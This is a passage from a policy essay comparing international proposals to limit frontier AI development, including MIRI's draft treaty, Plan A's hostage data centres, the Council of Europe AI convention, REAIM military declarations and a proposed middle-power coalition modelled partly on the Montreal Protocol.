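The plan relies on a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction". Each power puts computers where the other can reach them, so a power that breaks the deal loses the machines it would need to benefit from breaking it. According to Friedman, the scenario has Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

In the earlier arithmetic on cheating, inspections raise *p*, the chance of detecting cheating, while hostage computers mainly lower *d*, the value of detected cheating. If undetected cheating is worth 50, compliance 6 and detected cheating 2, inspectors need to catch 92% of violations to deter cheating. If the loss of the cheater's computers lowers the value of detected cheating to −50, they need to catch only 44%. This improvement disappears if the cheater can win with undiscovered computers, because the other side cannot destroy those.

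Much of the equipment for this does not exist yet. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, although in the scenario it is operating in about three years.

David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training could begin without these tools. Governments would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. With better tools, governments could then let them restart. MIRI's draft contains a similar rule, under which chips stay off wherever the technical body cannot verify their use. Immature verification therefore makes an agreement much more expensive, but not necessarily impossible.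 It also gives the companies with the most to lose from a shutdown a reason to pay for better verification.

### How the two designs handle mistrust

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop progress until it is safe, possibly for decades | Slow it until 2040 |
| Frontier training | Banned | Allowed, with public records |
| Research | Partly banned | Published |
| Who can stop a cheating superpower | The other one, by sanctions, sabotage or force | The other one, by halting or destroying computers |
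| Main danger | No response, or a war | A false alarm, or hackers who seize the off switch |

MIRI appears to rely on an international body, and Plan A on direct exposure to a rival. MIRI's body would have real power over most countries, since it could deny them chips with the support of both the United States and China, but it could do little more than collect evidence against either of those two founders. They would depend on their own strength about as much as under Plan A, but would have cruder ways to use it.

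MIRI mentions switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, as an option for parties worried about withdrawal, but leaves them out of its draft agreement to keep the deterrent minimal. Omitting switches altogether seems a mistake for a treaty between two nuclear powers, because a reversible switch would give the injured side a response to try before it considered bombing. Engineers would first have to build a switch that both militaries trusted and that nobody else could use.

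### Terms that both capitals could accept

Friedman's main objection is to Plan A's bargain. It would give China American methods and time to catch up, terms that Washington would likely refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspections will not help if no terms suit both governments.

The strength of this objection depends on what each government expects to happen without a deal. Suppose Washington values winning the race at 100, a shared future under a deal at 60 and a catastrophe at −100. Suppose also that, without a deal, the United States will win unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *q*, and that a deal would remove this risk. Racing is then worth 100 − 200*q* on average, so the deal is better only if *q* is above 20%. If Washington values a catastrophe at −1,000, as someone who thinks it would mean human extinction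 might, the deal is better if *q* is above about 4%.

MIRI argues that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt. It would be enough under the second set of values but not the first. Friedman is probably right about the present governments, since neither acts as though it held the second set. A serious accident or a smaller American lead could change that.

Friedman has a better argument about China. According to Friedman, Plan A's FAQ assumes that Beijing will become interested in superintelligence once the stakes are evident. But Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI in an international system that exposes their research and constrains their army. If so, more information would not persuade them, and Plan A's supporters would need to offer something else.

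MIRI's draft would require different concessions. A limit below the level of many existing models would cancel much of the American lead in training. China could also buy American chips more easily, since sales between parties would carry a presumption of approval. But the research limits also cover chip design and manufacture, and either founding country could block a sale of chipmaking equipment. China would have to stop trying to catch up in the industry where it is furthest behind and most wants independence. Beijing may find that as hard to accept as Washington would find giving away research under Plan A.

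Friedman also doubts that an American president could reorganise the industry so quickly. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear the companies' objections. MIRI suggests that the government could take control of chips for public use and pay compensation, as the constitution requires, but that would be slow and very expensive. *Introducing Plan A* assumes the political will from the start, describing an America "blessed with some extra foresight and determination". The scenario can therefore test whether the plan would work once adopted, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone would adopt it.

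Friedman reports that the plan's drafters individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply a 2 to 8% chance of a deal that is made and stays intact for a decade. If the risk were the same every year, a deal made in 2029 would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting intact until 2040. These odds are poor, but they are not a decisive argument against trying. A deal that failed after six years would still have allowed six years of safety research, although both countries might also have used that time to build chips for the race that followed.

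Finally, Friedman argues that hostage data centres invite an early attack, because nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike and these computers could not. The comparison is slightly off, because the data centres correspond to the vulnerable cities in nuclear deterrence rather than the protected missiles. If China destroyed American computers in Mongolia, the United States could still destroy Chinese ones in Canada.

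However, computers are more useful in a crisis than hostages usually are, so a government that expected to lose them might rush to train a better model or copy its existing ones to a hidden site. A false alarm could start that rush. Canada and Mongolia might also refuse to host foreign computers that a superpower had plans to bomb.

### Counting chips without judging motives

The NIPP argument in the previous section, that AI is too general-purpose for arms control, comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Their example is a model that writes a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, without any change that an inspector could see. (A note says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of the authors.)

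This is a good objection to a treaty that bans harmful uses, but not to a limit on training, because the inspector does not need to know what the model is for. MIRI's draft explicitly presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence, so it avoids the Biological Weapons Convention's reliance on purpose.

The objection does apply to MIRI's research ban. Inspectors would have to decide whether a new algorithm was meant for medical diagnosis or for making general AI cheaper to train, and it could easily serve both purposes. Visitors to Soviet vaccine plants faced a similar question. Plan A largely avoids this problem by letting researchers work on what they like as long as they publish it, though enforcing it would still require finding research kept secret.

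A chip inventory also cannot show whether a government intends to keep the agreement next year. Friedman makes this point about Plan A, and is right that governments need reasons other than monitoring to stay in a treaty. But governments signed missile treaties without knowing each other's future intentions. They needed enough warning to respond if the other side stopped complying, and inspectors stationed permanently at large data centres might provide such warning for an AI treaty.

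### Would only China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg expect that China would sign a treaty and break it, while American courts would make American companies obey. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They think China wants AI limits because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

The Soviet biological programme is good evidence for this fear. But the treaty it violated had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union did destroy its missiles under a treaty that had them. The German case differs because other governments knew about the violations and chose not to act. Both drafts at least allow for the possibility that a party may cheat, and neither requires the United States to take China's word. Plan A does more to address the lack of will to respond, because pressing a switch takes less courage than starting a war.

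Dodge and Hochberg are right that the same inspections could work better in one country than in the other. Even with the asylum that MIRI's draft promises, a Chinese engineer who exposed a military project would take a far greater risk than an American engineer, who can go to journalists, Congress or a court. Equal rules for interviews and whistleblowers would reveal more about the United States than about China. Power sensors and chip counts are less prone to this bias, so the objection is again strongest against the research ban, which depends on what people disclose.

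They also warn that the side that obeys learns less about the forbidden weapon than the side that cheats. This is another point against MIRI's design, because compliant American researchers might not recognise a breakthrough that a secret project had made years before. Public research under Plan A would lessen that danger, but it could also spread dangerous knowledge. Dodge and Hochberg say this happened with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, when some countries used nuclear technology and training meant for peaceful purposes in their weapons programmes.

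They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that Western control over these supplies will last five to ten years. But they also describe how badly the present controls work, including a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If Washington cannot track its chips well enough for a treaty, it will have trouble tracking them for an embargo. This problem does not refute their proposal, because an embargo can do some good even when it leaks, whereas a ban on superintelligence may fail because of one hidden site. Better chip tracking would therefore help either policy.

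### Treaties that make things worse

McBride and Thierer (2025) warn in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published before both drafts, that an agreement meant to promote security could undermine it. If the United States accepted limits, rivals could catch up or overtake it. They favour dialogue but oppose binding constraints, and think authoritarian governments would use the negotiations to weaken international norms.

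Much of their criticism is about treaties that require AI to be "safe", "fair" or "aligned" with values that countries do not share. MIRI's draft avoids most of this criticism by counting operations and chips. They also doubt that companies would give foreigners deep access to their models and code. This is a real obstacle to Plan A's openness and to MIRI's rule that inspectors may examine the code and data for medium-sized runs. It matters less for the ban on the largest runs, because power use and network traffic could reveal a lot about them.

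McBride and Thierer accept that governments could monitor nuclear weapons because the goal was clear and the components were scarce, costly or hard to move. Frontier AI chips still fit most of that description. McBride and Thierer expect training to become much cheaper, and if they are right, the case for both drafts will weaken with time. Someone who believes the danger is serious could equally conclude from this that governments should hurry.

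Their general warning is sound, and both drafts have provisions that could do harm. MIRI's draft permits attacks on "credible evidence", which could give a government legal cover to strike a rival that had done nothing wrong, as doubtful intelligence did in Iraq. The council would review each attack afterwards, but a founder that had attacked could veto any finding against it. Plan A's off switches could cut off hospitals and power companies that had come to depend on AI. Neither danger is a reason to reject every treaty, but negotiators would be wise to test the switches on unimportant systems first and to leave out the advance permission for air strikes.

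Friedman would begin with much less: notices of large projects, limited visits to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for catastrophic abilities, crisis hotlines and, in return, some relief from export controls. Concessions would be reversible, and Plan A would be a distant possibility. MIRI also describes a staged path, starting with a joint declaration by the United States and China. It lists hotlines among the steps governments could take now, and the two countries have since agreed on such a channel for AI incidents.

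MIRI is more worried about delay. While the parties build confidence, chips spread to more places, training becomes cheaper and governments may begin to hide military data centres. Friedman worries that an agreement made in a hurry will not survive the next change of leadership. Early work on chip registers would help with both problems, because it could begin under national law and would still be useful if the treaty took ten years.

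## AI agreements and proposals that start without the two powers

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A both need the United States and China to act first, but other governments have not waited for them. Middle powers, which are states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in AI, have helped produce one AI treaty and three declarations on military AI. None of these limits how powerful a system anyone may build. A far more ambitious proposal is for middle powers to form a coalition against superintelligence and pressure the United States and China until they join.

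### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened the first binding AI treaty for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The treaty's parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, which signed on the first day under President Biden. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026.

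The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which together have little more than half a million people, have all signed and could supply the missing four. The United States and China were therefore not the reason the treaty was still not in force in late September 2026, when Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) examined the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new laws, while a signature brings most of the prestige immediately. Governments may also fear that the parties' joint interpretations will gradually narrow their freedom to regulate, especially if competitors accept no such duties. The EU was able to ratify first because its AI Act already covers much of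 what the convention requires.

China took no part in the drafting, so it cannot sign. Once the convention is in force, the parties could invite China to join, but only if they all agreed.

The Council of Europe's convention (2024) excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A company could probably train a superintelligence without breaching the convention. For private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit the treaty's effect.

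Each party must set up an independent body at home to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of all the parties within two years and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Mujib Jimoh, a lawyer whose work Portfolio describes, calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but has so far worked mainly as a signal. The most useful duty may be the modest one of considering whether some uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights that they need a ban, because such bans can work in one country at a time.

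### Three declarations on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Each summit ended with a document that governments could endorse. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports how many endorsed the first document, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports how many endorsed the second, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) reports how many endorsed the third.

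| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

None of the three is legally binding, and nobody checks whether the endorsers follow them. The A Coruña text from REAIM is the most practical. It invites governments to test military AI, review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them and keep records for investigators to use after an accident. It also suggests confidence-building measures, such as crisis communications and visits to facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security".

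The Seoul document, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), went further on nuclear weapons by calling for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. That would cover at least some of the AI that interprets warnings for a president. China did not endorse it. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed on human control over only the decision itself. China may have preferred the narrower wording, or a deal with Washington alone.

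The A Coruña declaration omitted the earlier passage on nuclear weapons, but the United States and China still did not endorse it. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state had opposed or abstained on a UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons in 2025. Many middle powers held back too. Eighty-five states attended, and Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that some hesitated to sign because of tension between the United States and its European allies. Unlike the organisers of the landmine ban, who wrote a strict rule and accepted that the great powers would stay out, the REAIM hosts wrote mild texts that almost any state could endorse, but they still lost the great powers' support.

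### A coalition against superintelligence

The proposal for a middle-power coalition starts from a bleak view of the alternative. A country that cannot win the AI race, or stop it alone, may end up making what the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager": it allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. The drafters think most middle powers would do better to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, by the following means:

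- Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services.
- If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation.
- The agreement would fix in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would act together, so that the target could not easily single one out for revenge.
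- In extreme cases members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The trade rules have precedents, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose parties may not trade certain chemicals with states outside it. The self-defence clause would be a large departure from existing law, as the drafters admit, and it has the same fault as MIRI's advance permission for air strikes. The clause is also hard to believe as a threat against the United States, which has troops in Germany, Japan and South Korea.

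The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The GDP condition is fairly easy to meet, since the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together produce a little over a quarter of world GDP. But they have only about 9% of the world's people, so these rich American allies could not start the coalition by themselves. They would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Including such countries would make the coalition look less like a Western project, but it would also bring in governments that have little stake in the chip industry and need their money for other urgent things.

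The drafters want the threshold high enough for the coalition to exert real pressure and low enough to reach without a superpower's help. As the coalition grows, outsiders lose more markets and suppliers, and joining becomes more attractive. The drafters hope that the United States and China will eventually each have a reason not to be the last one outside, because whichever joined first could help the coalition isolate the other.

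This proposal disputes that a treaty must start with the United States and China, but its drafters accept that stopping superintelligence requires both countries to stop. They leave verification to a framework like the one in MIRI's draft, which works only once it is widely adopted. Until then the coalition would have no inspectors in either country. It could watch for big data centres by satellite, but the research that triggers its penalties would take place inside companies, and much of what its members know about foreign threats comes from American intelligence. Members would have to agree that the United States had done such research before they could punish it together.

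The flip also depends on how quickly the embargo hurts. A superpower that joined would stop its own frontier work, while its rival could carry on with the chips it already had. If the rival expected to finish before the embargo hurt, the first to join would lose. The drafters recognise this problem in general terms, saying that the earlier states adopt the agreement, the more likely it is that diplomacy and trade alone will be enough.

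The previous section's first example, in which a deal was worth 60 to Washington, gives a rough estimate of how large the penalties must be. On the same values, racing with a 10% risk of catastrophe is worth 80, so sanctions would have to reduce that value by more than 20 to change Washington's choice. If American leaders thought the risk was 18%, racing would be worth 64, and a reduction of 5 would be enough. The coalition could therefore gain as much by persuading Washington of the danger as by imposing a severe embargo, and at lower cost.

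### What the Montreal Protocol had

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful treaty to use trade to draw in reluctant states. Members could not import these chemicals, or later products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from countries outside the treaty unless those countries showed that they were keeping to its limits. Taiwan, which could not join, followed the rules to protect its exports.

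In 1990 the parties added a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. The fund began with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million promised if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the threat and the money worked together, and a middle-power coalition could copy both to recruit countries like Brazil or Indonesia. It could offer them chips, shared computing power or access to safe AI systems, and close its market to those that hosted forbidden research. The proposal relies much more on threats than on payments. A fund to compensate any member singled out for retaliation would be a useful addition, and is probably the part of the Montreal design that transfers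 best.

Several other conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol do not apply to AI. The United States was a leading producer of CFCs and one of the protocol's strongest supporters. American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the country far more than it cost, even if no other country made cuts. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes, whereas a company that gives up superintelligence has nothing comparable to sell.

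The protocol also differed in its threshold for entry into force, which required countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. If an AI agreement required countries with two thirds of the world's AI compute, the United States could block it alone, since it has 72%. The proposal avoids this by counting GDP and population, which measure how much pressure a coalition can apply but not how much of the dangerous activity it controls.

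Finally, CFCs drift across borders, where other countries can detect them, but a secret training run leaves no such evidence abroad. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and no one needed permission to inspect a Chinese factory. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

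### How much the chip suppliers could demand

The coalition's main economic leverage would be the chip industry. Besides ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's factories, it would probably also have South Korea's memory chips, made by Samsung and SK Hynix, and ultra-pure materials from Japan, which leads in that field, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, lists export controls on ASML's machines as one tool for middle powers that want to slow AI, though using it might hurt the Dutch and European economies.

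Forethought, a research group, has described how middle powers could use such advantages for a different purpose. It expects American companies to build superintelligence first and wants allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to keep their access to it. These countries could host data centres, buy AI services on a large scale and invest in the companies, so that cutting them off would be expensive. If the United States still refused them access, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments would now consider.

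Middle powers cannot easily pursue both plans. A threat to supply China works only if they are willing to speed up Chinese AI, which the coalition exists to prevent. And the more their hospitals and factories depend on American models, the more the coalition's ban on outsiders' AI services would hurt them. Forethought also wants middle powers to demand a pause if the United States seems close to total dominance. It expects Washington might refuse, since a leader that sees little risk of losing control of its AI would give up a lot by pausing. It therefore wants them to also demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to attack or subjugate them, but admits that this would be very hard to verify.

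All these plans assume that a government that controls a vital supplier can bargain with a superpower. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests this assumption on the strongest case available. From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China immersion lithography machines, which are one generation behind the company's best. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 but did not impose controls until June, and they licensed more shipments after that. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% to 29% within a year.

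Former officials told Dylan that the two governments had settled the timetable in advance and that the Dutch revoked the extra licences after Washington complained, which suggests the Dutch had less leverage than it appears. American officials could always have applied their own law to ASML's machines, which contain American technology. One called this option a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because President Biden wanted good relations with allies, and none of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

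Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage over a superpower only if the superpower has no easy substitute for what it supplies, the superpower would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power would, and the middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough. ASML meets the first condition, but the Netherlands on its own fails the other two.

The case is weaker evidence about what a coalition could do, because the Dutch acted alone and never threatened to withhold anything from the United States. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do far more damage, and its members could share the burden. But ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, not to AI companies, so the coalition could hurt American laboratories quickly only if Taiwan and South Korea stopped shipping chips. Both depend on the United States for protection against a neighbour,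 and Taiwan, which has the most leverage, is the least able to use it.

This kind of leverage also weakens when it is used. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recounts that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that limits on chips did not stop China's DeepSeek from releasing a strong, cheap model, because its engineers found ways to get more from the chips they had. An embargo would probably slow both superpowers, but slowing them is not enough for a coalition that aims to prevent superintelligence.

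### Pressure on single members

The United States could pressure the coalition's members separately, offering one a trade deal and threatening another's defence. The drafters accept this criticism and say they had no time to address it in their first version. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but think the coalition will hold only if its leaders are convinced of the danger. They believe a government that expects even a well-controlled superintelligence to end its independence would be hard to buy off. That is plausible, but elections can replace such a government within a few years.

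Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists some of the tools Washington could use even against a much milder group: licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms for cloud computing, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. The EU, Japan and South Korea have also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments they could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent it. The immediate target seems to have been a new Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording would also cover a middle-power coalition.

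Dependence on American models makes this pressure stronger. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the order was lifted. A hospital in Lyon that relied on them would have had to replace them immediately.

Middle powers cannot quickly build enough AI capacity to rival the United States and China. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for large AI data centres. This gap matters less to the coalition's drafters than to governments that want their own frontier models, because an embargo doesn't require matching anyone's spending. It matters to the drafters mainly because the companies and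 the US government have so much at stake that they will fight hard to continue developing AI.

Brookings responds to these weaknesses with a more modest plan. Middle powers would stockpile chips, make it easy to move work between suppliers, and keep freely available models as a fallback. They would also pool some of their public purchasing. In the EU alone, governments spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases of all kinds. Brookings does not want middle powers to use chip supplies as a weapon, because that would invite confrontation. The plan would make a country harder to bully, and so better able to join a coalition later, but it would not slow AI down.

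The two approaches could be used one after the other. A government that cut off American AI services today would seriously harm itself, but it might manage after five years of working on alternatives. By the drafters' own reasoning, though, five years could be too long.

### If neither power ever joined

A coalition that included neither the United States nor China could not reliably prevent superintelligence. Any limits its members placed on themselves would cover at most about 18% of the world's AI compute, the share outside those two countries, and the chips already in the United States and China would keep working for years.

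The embargo could still cause a delay, because tighter supplies of chips and machines would slow the growth of computing power in both countries. If the members kept to it together, neither superpower would gain much of an advantage over the other from it. It is impossible to say how long the delay would last, since both would spend heavily on replacements.

The members could also ban forbidden training on their own territory, so that a company could not escape American or Chinese rules by moving to France or Japan. This would matter most if the United States and China later agreed on a pause of their own, because that pause could not last long if other countries were free to catch up. A coalition with working export controls and a register of chips would already have much of what is needed to enforce such a pause.

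The third contribution is technical. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers should now build international safety frameworks with the American companies. Middle powers could build a test data centre, let American and Chinese engineers attack its monitoring equipment, and publish the results. Norway's seismologists had some credibility in assessing the American accusation against China in 2026 because they worked for neither side. No one has that role in AI yet, and a middle power could start preparing for it without either superpower signing anything.
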